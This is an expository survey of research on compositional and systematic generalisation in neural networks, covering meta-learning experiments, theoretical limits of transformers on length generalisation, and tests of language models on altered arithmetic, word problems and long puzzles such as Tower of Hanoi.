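An ordinary network learns one language, and it can do well by storing in its weights what each word does. Lake and Baroni suggested in their SCAN paper that training on many related languages might push a network to find the rules they share. They returned to this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). In meta-learning, a network practises on many small learning problems so that it will be good at the next one.

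In their version, meta-learning for compositionality, each practice problem is called an episode and has its own invented language. A program generates it as follows:

1. It assigns four made-up words to four colours at random.
2. It invents three function words. For each, it chooses whether the word takes one argument or two, and whether an argument can be a whole phrase or only a single word.
3. It gives each function word a random output pattern, with at most eight items. If "lug" comes between u and x, the output might be x u x u u.
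4. It writes up to 14 study examples with their translations, and 10 queries.

The transformer received a query and all the study examples as one long input, and had to produce the right sequence of colours. It was trained on 100,000 episodes. "Lug" meant something different in each, so the network had to get its meaning from the study examples. The network was small, with 1.4 million weights, and had no added symbolic parts. Its weights did not change during the test.

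In one version of the test language, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it. Translating "wif blicket dax kiki lug" starts with "wif blicket dax", which is green red green. "Kiki" then puts the blue from "lug" in front, giving blue green red green.

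Lake and Baroni gave this task to 25 people, who got 80.7% of the queries exactly right, and 72.5% of those with longer outputs than any study example. When the network sampled its answers from its own probabilities, it scored 82.4% and 77.8%. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs scored 100%. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 study examples got no queries right in ten runs.

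The close match with people is less impressive than it looks. In a fifth of the training queries, Lake and Baroni replaced the right answer with one produced by mistakes that people tend to make, such as translating each word into exactly one colour, so the network was bound to reproduce some of those mistakes. The 100% result is more interesting because it shows that the network could extract and combine the rules of a language it had not practised on.

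Lake and Baroni also applied the method to SCAN and COGS, this time without training the network to imitate people. They shuffled the meanings of words from one episode to the next, so that "jump" might stand for walking in one and looking in another. On SCAN's new-verb split, the error rate fell from 99.27% for an ordinary transformer to 0.22%. On the COGS cases with new words in familiar structures, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. They still had to specify groups of interchangeable words, as in data augmentation, but the network had no built-in variables or rules. This is strong evidence that a network can use new words in familiar constructions without built-in symbols.

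However, the method had a 100% error rate on SCAN's length split and on each of the three COGS cases with new structures. The network could handle longer outputs in the invented languages, but its training episodes had included outputs of up to eight colours.

### Whether the practice supplies the systematicity

Critics attribute most of the network's success to its training episodes. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni held back for validation with the training languages. Ignoring differences in words and colours, they found that 179 of the 200 had a combination of function rules that had already occurred in training. The network might therefore have learned a large stock of rule patterns and how to match new words to them. Even so, it scored only 41% on one of the languages, where it confused a word for "twice"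 with a word for "thrice".

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the network on rules just outside its training range. The network had practised with words that repeat a colour between two and eight times. It could not learn a word that repeats a colour nine times, or one that leaves the colour as it is. When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had practised with three and five.

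The network also made odd errors inside its range. The study examples show the new word, say "blue", only by itself. The network could translate "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but it gave the intended answer to "red surround blue after blue thrice" for only 46% of the possible assignments of words and colours. Shuffling the study examples, as Lake suggested, raised this to 64%, but their order should not matter to a system that has found the rules.

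In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of the transformer, which reached 95.2% accuracy on the standard validation queries. Within the range of query lengths used in training, its accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word queries to 64.5% on eight-word ones. On nine-word queries, it fell to 16.3%. The network sometimes applied each of two rules correctly but failed when one had to act on the output of the other. Doubling the network's width from 128 to 256 added only about two percentage points to the validation score, so these failures probably don't come from a lack of capacity.

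Lake and Baroni had already conceded much of this in 2023, when they wrote that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes but does not automatically extend to forms of generalisation that the network has not practised. They argue in its defence that people need practice too. Children get better at combining functions between infancy and preschool, and people spend years at school learning mathematics and logic. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, add that people also grow up surrounded by symbolic systems, so it is fair for a network to learn from the products of such systems.

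This is a good answer to the claim that systematicity doesn't count if it comes from training, but a much weaker answer to the failure with nine repetitions. Although Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new rules, it's hard to believe that an adult who had learned words for repeating something two to eight times would be baffled by a word for repeating it nine times.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also revive Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation of why all human minds are systematic. No test score could provide that explanation, but the question matters mainly for theories of the mind.

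### Practice and varied data since 2023

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) argues that meta-learning gives networks reusable mechanisms, such as counters, that they use when learning a new task, rather than a general preference for simple rules. This would explain both the successes and the failures, since a network might have a mechanism for one kind of rule but not for another.

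The results of Willkomm and colleagues fit this picture. Their networks handled a larger vocabulary without losing accuracy, and they could combine familiar components of rules in new pairs. Word meanings had changed in every training episode, but the lengths and forms of rules had varied much less, and the networks were fragile when these changed. Evening out the training data is not enough to fix this. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made all rule lengths from two to eight equally common, the resulting network struggled to generalise at all. Giving a network more study examples at test can also reduce its accuracy. One of Willkomm and colleagues' transformers, trained with 15 study examples per episode, fell from 88% to 41% when the number at test rose from 25 to 40.

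Large language models get far more variety from ordinary text. Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. They also mention a later model that could write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have been in its training data. But Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4 scored only 58% on the invented-language task in Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiments. GPT-4 is now an old model, but its score shows that training on a huge and varied body of text did not automatically produce the skill that a tiny transformer acquired through the right training.

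So networks given ordinary training on perfectly regular data often apply the rules inconsistently, as the defenders of symbols had predicted, but building in symbols is not the only remedy. Woydt and colleagues favour hybrid systems and think networks need symbolic representations, but even they allow that training might produce these representations. They suggest letting a model propose rules, check them against the examples and correct them before it answers. They see the training of reasoning models as a step in that direction. Lake and Baroni's network had to answer without these intermediate steps.

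## 2020 to 2026: mathematical results on what networks can compute and extend

A poor test score doesn't show why a network failed. Its architecture may be unable to compute the right answer, or training may have missed weights that would have worked. Mathematical work since 2020 separates three questions. The first is what an architecture can express, meaning whether any setting of its weights gives the right answer on every input. The second is whether training finds such weights, because gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, may settle on others. The third is whether weights that fit the training data perfectly also work on inputs beyond it. In Marcus's copying experiment, weights that copy every number existed, but the ones that training found worked only for even numbers.

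### Why a network continues in straight lines

The simplest way to test a network outside its training data is to give it a larger number than any it was trained on. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Plotted against a single input, a ReLU unit's output is a line that bends once. A network adds up many such lines, so its output is a chain of straight segments. With enough segments it can follow a curve closely, but after the last bend it continues in a straight line.

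Suppose a network learns x² from examples between x = 0 and x = 4. At x = 4 the curve has a height of 16 and a slope of 8. If the network continues in a straight line at that slope, its answer at x = 10 is 16 + 8 × 6 = 64, but the right answer is 100. At x = 100 it gives 784 instead of 10,000. More examples between 0 and 4 would improve the fit there but barely improve the answer at x = 10.

In principle, the last bend in a network's output could lie far outside the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output approaches a straight line in every direction away from the origin, and that the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. Their theorem covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitesimally small steps. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became almost perfectly straight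 immediately outside the training range. They also proved that a network can learn a linear function everywhere if its training data cover every direction from the origin.

This helps explain why some built-in structure works. The shortest distance to a town is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the distance to the neighbour plus the length of the connecting road. If designers build the minimum, which is nonlinear, into a network that passes information along the roads, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear, and it can then handle larger maps. The built-in structure is a single operation that suits the problem, without variables or a logic engine.

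Not every network extrapolates linearly. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with units that square their input, two-layer networks extrapolated x² well, but four-layer networks did not. Language models differ from these networks because they receive a number such as 10 as a string of digits rather than as a point along an axis, and they have difficulty with large numbers because the strings are long.

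### Tracking swapped cups

State tracking means following a situation as it changes, such as working out where five objects end up when each is hidden under a cup and someone repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. People do this by updating their mental picture after every swap. A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes the whole sequence in parallel. When there are more swaps than layers, it can't use a separate layer for each swap.

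Theorists describe this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using a reasonable number of gates that can count their inputs. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews proofs that a fixed-depth transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. The five-cup problem is outside TC⁰ if, as complexity theorists generally believe, TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. In that case, no setting of such a transformer's weights can solve it for every number of swaps.

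A chain of thought removes the obstacle because the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, and the next step needs only that arrangement and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically, the gain is slight. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The proofs assume an idealised form of attention and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the input.

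Tracking the cups takes more sequential steps as the number of swaps grows. A model can get those steps from extra layers as well as from writing, so this result does not prove that models need external symbols. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length, because swaps can be combined. With eight swaps, one round of layers merges them in pairs into four rearrangements, the next round leaves two, and a third leaves one, so doubling the number of swaps adds only one round. They calculated that 32 layers are enough for any task of this kind on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. The limit therefore hardly matters for a large model on inputs of ordinary length, and the practical question is whether training finds the right weights.

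### Memory and length in 20,910 networks

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) studied what networks learn through training. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols.

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks by the memory they require. A machine needs to remember only one bit to tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, a task called parity. Reversing a string requires a stack, a pile from which the machine can take only the top item. Writing a string twice requires a tape that the machine can move along in both directions. Delétang and colleagues gave some recurrent networks (RNNs) a stack or a tape that held vectors, which the networks had to learn to use during training. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the longer strings for the best training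 run of each kind, where guessing would score 50.

| Task | Plain RNN | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |

For the recurrent networks, the kind of memory predicted success quite well. The networks that failed still failed with more data and longer training, even when they had enough capacity to fit the training strings perfectly. Delétang and colleagues also examined some of the successful networks. On string reversal, the network with a stack had learned to add each symbol to the stack until the input ended and then remove them one by one.

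This is good evidence for building in a suitable memory but not evidence for building in rules, because the designers supplied the stack and the network learned the procedure. Even the plain recurrent network succeeded on parity.

The transformers did badly partly because they had to answer without a chain of thought. They also label each position with a code, and they had not seen the codes for positions beyond 40 in training. On string reversal, the activity in the first layer looked completely different at lengths 40 and 150. Delétang and colleagues note that a failure shows only that their training procedure found no solution, and that their tests covered only lengths up to 500 symbols.

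### Which procedures transformers extend

Transformers can extend some procedures to longer sequences than those they were trained on. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 50 numbers. It then counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. A program for this task finds the two endpoints, reads the last number written, and adds one unless it has reached the end. These steps are the same for a sequence of any length.

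Zhou and colleagues wrote such programs in RASP-L, a small language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops or branches, because a transformer has none. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs when three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can compute the right next token at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can do the same.
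3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails elsewhere.

Marcus's even numbers break the last condition, since a program that always ends its answer in 0 fits them perfectly.

Addition in its usual format has no known short program of this kind. One difficulty is that finding the two digits that belong in the same column requires counting positions. Zhou and colleagues put matching markers beside these digits, so that 54 + 37 becomes something like "a5 b4 + a3 b7" and the model can look for the other "b" instead of counting. With changes of this sort, they got transformers trained from scratch to add numbers longer than any in training, and to do parity on longer strings too. The markers work much like variable names, so better external symbols improved the network's reliability without a change to the network itself. *Looped Transformers for Length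 Generalization* (2024) instead supplies the missing loop by running the same layers repeatedly, more times for harder problems. This method outperforms the usual ones on copying, parity and addition.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their theorem concerns an ideal learner that sees every input up to half of some length n and picks nearly the simplest transformer that fits them all. If n is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length n for a class of functions that includes everything that can be written in C-RASP. C-RASP is a language for counting symbols and comparing the counts, such as checking whether a string has more a's than b's. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) summarises a range of experiments in which transformers trained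 in the ordinary way generalised to longer inputs on tasks with C-RASP programs but not on the others, although some transformer could in principle have solved each task.

However, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can take the size of a C-RASP program and calculate how long the training examples must be to identify it, even if the program has only two layers. The proof uses programs that accept a string only if the counts of its letters solve a given equation in whole numbers. An algorithm that could calculate this length could also decide whether any such equation has a solution, which mathematicians have long known to be impossible. For transformers whose numbers have fixed precision, as on real hardware, an algorithm can calculate a sufficient length, but in the worst case that length grows exponentially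 with the size of the program.

This result limits the guarantees that examples alone can provide, but it limits symbolic learners as much as networks. The learner in the proof could list explicit programs and test each against the data, and it still could not determine when to stop.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, applied the same theory to chains of thought. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary, length generalisation is guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰, which excludes the five cups problem. A transformer with the right weights could write out the arrangement after any number of swaps, but the theory does not guarantee that training on short chains leads to those weights.

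Kraus and colleagues trace the difficulty to two operations that transformers extend poorly: copying arbitrary strings, and finding the most recent value of something that changes repeatedly. They solve the first by giving every memory location its own marker, or signpost, from a supply that grows with the problem. For the second, the model records changes instead of values. If a cell starts at 0 and the log contains "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1", the cell has changed to 1 twice and away from it once, so it must now hold 1. The model can work this out by counting, without finding the latest entry. With both methods, the ideal learner can learn to run any computer program at any length.

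Real training gave more modest results. Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers on lengths up to 30 and tested them up to 60. The models solved parity reliably at twice the training length when they recorded changes, but failed with an ordinary chain of thought. On a version of the five-cups task, signposts extended the chain to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the result further. Similar formats also helped three existing language models without retraining. Performance therefore depends heavily on how a model writes its steps, not only on whether it can write them.

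### Exactness at inference

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim that something like symbols is necessary. They argue that a system is correct outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses when it answers is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. By this they mean that its parts and operations match those of the process on every allowable input, not just those in the training data. For example, the formula x × x is equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding, but a chain of straight segments isn't, however closely it follows the curve between 0 and 4.

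The criterion applies only when a system answers. The system may search for the right structure by gradient descent, trial and error or any other method, as long as it answers using the structure it found and not the approximation that guided the search.

Rocha and colleagues distinguish exact from discrete. If the chance of rain is 0.3, and the street gets wet with probability 0.9 when it rains and 0.2 when it doesn't, the chance of a wet street is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. This is a continuous quantity, but the calculation is exact for these three starting numbers and for any others. A network that classifies photographs of streets as "wet" or "dry" gives a discrete answer, but the boundary between the two answers is fitted to examples and may be wrong for an unfamiliar kind of street.

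Most systems mix fitted and exact parts. According to a rule from Rocha and colleagues, an answer from such a system inherits the weaknesses of every fitted part used to calculate it, but not those of other fitted parts. In one of their experiments, a model calculates a point's distance from the centre exactly, then uses fitted networks to turn that distance into an answer. Its error stays at about 0.05 at angles missing from the training data but rises to 4.88 at missing distances, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks without the built-in symmetry.

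If each step in a chain introduces an error of at most ε and can multiply the error it receives by at most L, then the total error after n steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). With ε = 0.0001 and L = 2, the error after 20 steps could reach about 105. An exact step introduces no error, so a chain of exact steps stays exact. But the bound depends heavily on L. With the same ε, if each step halves the error it receives, the total never exceeds 0.0002.

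The criterion divides hybrid systems in a way that has little to do with how much logic they contain:

- Logic Tensor Networks fail. They accept rules written in full first-order logic, but neural networks decide how true each basic statement is, so a new object gets a fitted guess.
- Differentiable inductive logic programming passes. It uses gradient descent to search for rules, then extracts a discrete program and discards the network. One such program, learned from the integers 0 to 6, works on integers of any size.
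- Tensor Logic passes in one setting. It stores a relation such as "parent" as a table of 0s and 1s and finds grandparents by multiplying the table by itself. The arithmetic is that of an ordinary network, yet the result is the same as applying the rule. A person who isn't in the table has no row, however, so the method is exact only for a fixed list of people.

A logic component is therefore no guarantee of reliability, which is a useful warning to anyone comparing hybrid systems by their diagrams.

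In one experiment, Rocha and colleagues trained networks on the function sin(x² + y²), using points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the centre, and tested them at distances up to 4. The networks' average error was more than 4, although the function always stays between −1 and 1. A search through formulas recovered the function itself. Because sine repeats, the recovered formula also showed that 56.3% of the distant test points corresponded to values already covered in training. The formula's error on those points was about 10⁻¹⁶.

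But the search had sine in its vocabulary. When Rocha and colleagues removed it, the search returned a wrong formula, which fit the training data poorly enough to reveal the error. The experiment therefore compares a learner whose designers supplied the right function with one whose designers did not. Rocha and colleagues largely accept this. They argue that in every successful architecture they examine, people supplied the exact part, and that making such a system larger only enlarges its fitted part.

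### Whether exactness requires symbols

Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem. Even if it is true, it does not show that symbols are required. A ReLU network can learn the function |x|, which consists of two straight lines, and extend it correctly to inputs of any size. The network meets the criterion because its native representation happens to be the right one, but this is not symbolic reasoning in the usual sense. The criterion requires that the true mechanism be represented. This is much the same as requiring symbolic structure when the mechanism is a rule over arbitrary objects, such as the rule that defines a grandparent, but not when it is a smooth physical law.

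The claim also risks being circular, because a system that gives exactly the right output for every possible input must, in some sense, compute the right function. The claim has content only if it rules something out, and it seems to rule out an ordinary network learning to be exact by itself. The plain recurrent network that mastered parity seems to count against this. It learned by gradient descent on strings of up to 40 symbols and made no errors on the much longer test strings. Rocha and colleagues could reasonably reply that it had come to represent the true mechanism, since its internal states fell into four clusters, much like the states of a small machine. But they would then be conceding that training can produce exact structure that nobody built in.

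Parity is easier than x² because it has so few cases. Between any two examples of x² there are infinitely many other inputs on which a network can be slightly wrong. An update rule for parity has two possible states and two possible inputs, so a network only has to get close enough to the right answer in four cases for small errors not to matter. Language models get a similar benefit when they write their intermediate results. If a model gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.9 and writes it down, the next step receives a 7, without the remaining uncertainty. In the calculation about long chains, writing resets a small error to zero. Discreteness therefore does a lot to keep long reasoning reliable, but it isn't the same as exactness, because it can't help when the model's most probable digit is wrong.

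The criterion barely constrains a model that writes and runs programs. If a language model writes "x * x" and a computer runs it, the answer at x = 10 is 100, whatever the network would have guessed, because the computer does the multiplication. Rocha and colleagues accept this case. They count any search for a program as symbolic induction if the program is then run, even when a language model does the searching. The model can still write the wrong program, and running it exactly won't help. For systems of this kind, their argument supports using external symbols, not redesigning the network.

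Tools also help when the network is involved in producing every part of the answer. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained a recurrent-style model to add numbers by moving pointers through an external memory, reading and writing as it went. After training on numbers of up to five digits, the model could add numbers of 1,000 digits. This presumably worked because each step resembled those in training, with a couple of digits and perhaps a carry, even though the whole problem was far outside the training data.

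### Reliability from inexact parts

Forecasting record-breaking weather is a good test of whether exactness matters in practice, because the events fall outside past experience. Physics-based forecasts solve equations of atmospheric motion, which stay the same when a record is broken, while AI models learn from a few decades of past weather. An earlier global assessment found that AI models underpredicted record-breaking extremes and concluded that they could not extrapolate.

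*Beyond the record* (2026) disputes that conclusion. The assessment covered models that give a single forecast, and such models usually learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of a record 45 °C and a 70% chance of 40 °C, the average is 41.5 °C. A model that predicts this average will underpredict the record whenever it happens, even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) tested models that forecast a range of outcomes, and they missed far fewer heat records than the leading physics-based system. This doesn't rule out a limit further from the data, since a new record may be only slightly above the old one. But these models are more reliable than that system at the extremes people currently need to predict, even though they are not thought to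 contain the exact laws of the atmosphere.

Long calculations can also be reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed more than a million language-model steps without a mistake by sampling several answers to each step and taking a vote. Suppose a model is right 99 times in 100, and the system accepts an answer only when it leads by four votes. If the errors are independent, the system accepts a wrong answer about once in 96 million steps, so it completes a million-step task correctly about 99% of the time.

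Voting only removes errors that vary from one sample to the next. If a model has learned the wrong rule, its samples will tend to give the same wrong answer. If a hundred ReLU networks had each learned x² up to x = 4, nearly all of them would output something near 64 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 100.

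## 2023 to 2026: altered problems and long puzzles as tests of language models

When a language model gets a problem wrong, it may lack the right rule, or it may have the rule and slip while applying it. The difference matters because voting among several answers can remove slips but can't supply a missing rule. From 2023, researchers tried to distinguish the two in two ways. Some altered the numbers, conventions or wording of problems that models could already solve, while keeping the reasoning much the same. Others made puzzles longer without changing the rules. Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested, so many of the scores are out of date, but they still help to show what kinds of mistakes language models make.

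### Multiplying three-digit numbers

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem that combine many simple steps. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was solving logic-grid puzzles, which use clues such as "the cat's owner lives next to the red house" to work out who lives where. The third was choosing the numbers from a list that gave the highest possible total, without choosing two that were next to each other.

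ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and GPT-4 got 59%. On all three kinds of problem, accuracy fell towards zero as the problems got bigger. The models might have had too few examples in their training data, so Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

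They then trained it on worked solutions that set out each step before the answer, to test whether a chain of thought still works outside its training data. The model was again nearly perfect on problems of familiar sizes but failed on those that needed more steps or more numbers at once. Training far beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off, at a cost of $90,000 for the two versions, made no difference.

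Part of the explanation is that a learner can get much of a product right without multiplying the full numbers. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a table of 100 facts is enough to find it. The leading digits of the two numbers are also a good guide to the leading digit of the answer. The models learned these patterns, and they were more likely to get a problem right if its partial calculations had appeared in training. On four-digit by two-digit products, a size left out of training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one mistake. The model probably recalled or guessed many of these answers rather than deriving them from its written steps.

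Marcus (2023), in *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM*, draws a stronger conclusion from a similar experiment. Other researchers had trained a model, MathGLM, on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, but did worse as the numbers grew. Marcus points out that a pocket calculator gets 100% with no training. He argues that language models never learn the algorithm for multiplication, although some kind of hybrid might work.

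Both experiments show that particular models did not find the algorithm in data of a particular format. This does not show that models never find it. The format matters a great deal, since small transformers learned to add numbers longer than any in their training once researchers marked which digits belonged together.

Dziri and colleagues also argue mathematically that these models are bound to fail on long problems. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a calculation that has gone wrong recovers at each step with probability at most c. Over many steps, the chance of a correct answer falls to c/(c + ε) or lower. If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, that limit is about 9%.

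They assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate result seldom leads to the right answer by luck. This is reasonable for a model that writes each step once without checking it. But a model that checks its work and corrects its mistakes has a much higher c, and if c is 5%, the limit rises to 83%. The argument is therefore about systems that can't correct themselves, and it would apply equally to a person who never checked their arithmetic.

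### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

A failure on a long problem is hard to interpret, because the model may have had the right rule and made a mistake applying it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues kept the problems short and changed the rules. In one test, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 27 and 35, you start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three. You write 3 and carry 1, so the answer is 63, where base 10 would give 62. Someone who treats the base as a variable can use the same procedure for both and only has to change the base's value.

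Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks of this kind. The tasks included working with a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, judging chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places, and drawing conclusions from premises that contradict common sense. They also checked that each model understood the changed rule, for example by asking which number comes next in base 9.

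The models did consistently worse under the changed rules, whether or not they reasoned step by step. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain most of its failures.

All the models did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but much rarer. The accuracy of a general procedure for addition would not depend on how often people write about a base. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and most of the other bases but did not close it. In the logic task, the models were right more often when the premises were true in the real world, even though whether a conclusion follows depends only on the form of the premises.

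However, the models usually did better than chance under the changed rules, and those that did well on the ordinary version of a task tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also acknowledge that some altered tasks may be inherently harder, since base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. They expect that people would cope with the altered tasks given enough time, but they didn't test this.

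The models appeared to have something like a procedure for addition, but it was still partly tied to base ten.

### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates with variable names and numbers. For example, "Maya has 20 pencils and buys 15 more" might become "Omar has 32 pencils and buys 9 more". They generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and gave them to 25 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview.

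Scores varied from test to test, with a gap between the best and worst of more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the names in the problems affected scores less than changing the numbers, and adding clauses lowered scores further. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

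Chance could explain much of the variation. If a model gets each question right with probability 0.8, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points. Across 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The gap should be smaller if some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard, but gaps of 12 or 15 points are not surprising.

The results from the 21 models are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would do better on them. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested.

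When Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant detail to problems, the models' performance fell by up to 65%, which chance can't explain. In the pencil problem, the detail might be that five of the new pencils are slightly shorter than the others. The answer is still 35, but a model that uses every number might subtract five. The models did poorly even when their instructions included several worked examples of the same question.

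School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so language models usually guess well when they treat a number as relevant. That guess is based on how people write problems. A formal reasoner would use only what follows from the statements, and would ignore the length of the pencils.

More recent models do well on the original problems. In *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-6 Luna. To stop scores from bunching at the top, they turned off extended reasoning on GSM8K and reduced it on logic-grid puzzles, the kind GPT-4 had failed at in 2023. High scores on these problems are weak evidence of how well the same models handle irrelevant details.

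### Apple's four puzzles

By 2025, reasoning models could write tens of thousands of tokens before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used four puzzles to test how much this helped. Researchers can make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a program can check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another peg, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
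| Checker jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks world | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

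They found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, and wrote less. Reasoning models had a clear advantage on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones.

The reasoning models also wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which they began to fail. Then they started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping in the instructions, the models still failed at about the same sizes.

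Puzzles with shorter solutions were sometimes harder. Claude was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, typically making its first mistake around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this may be because larger river-crossing problems are rare on the web. They conclude that these models' problem-solving abilities do not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

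### What slips alone would do

To move ten discs in Tower of Hanoi, you move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the nine on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it solves the ten-disc puzzle with probability 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes and error rates.

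| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

When accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi is plotted against the number of discs, a constant rate of small errors looks like a sudden collapse. The collapse therefore doesn't show that a model's reasoning works up to eight discs and then fails.

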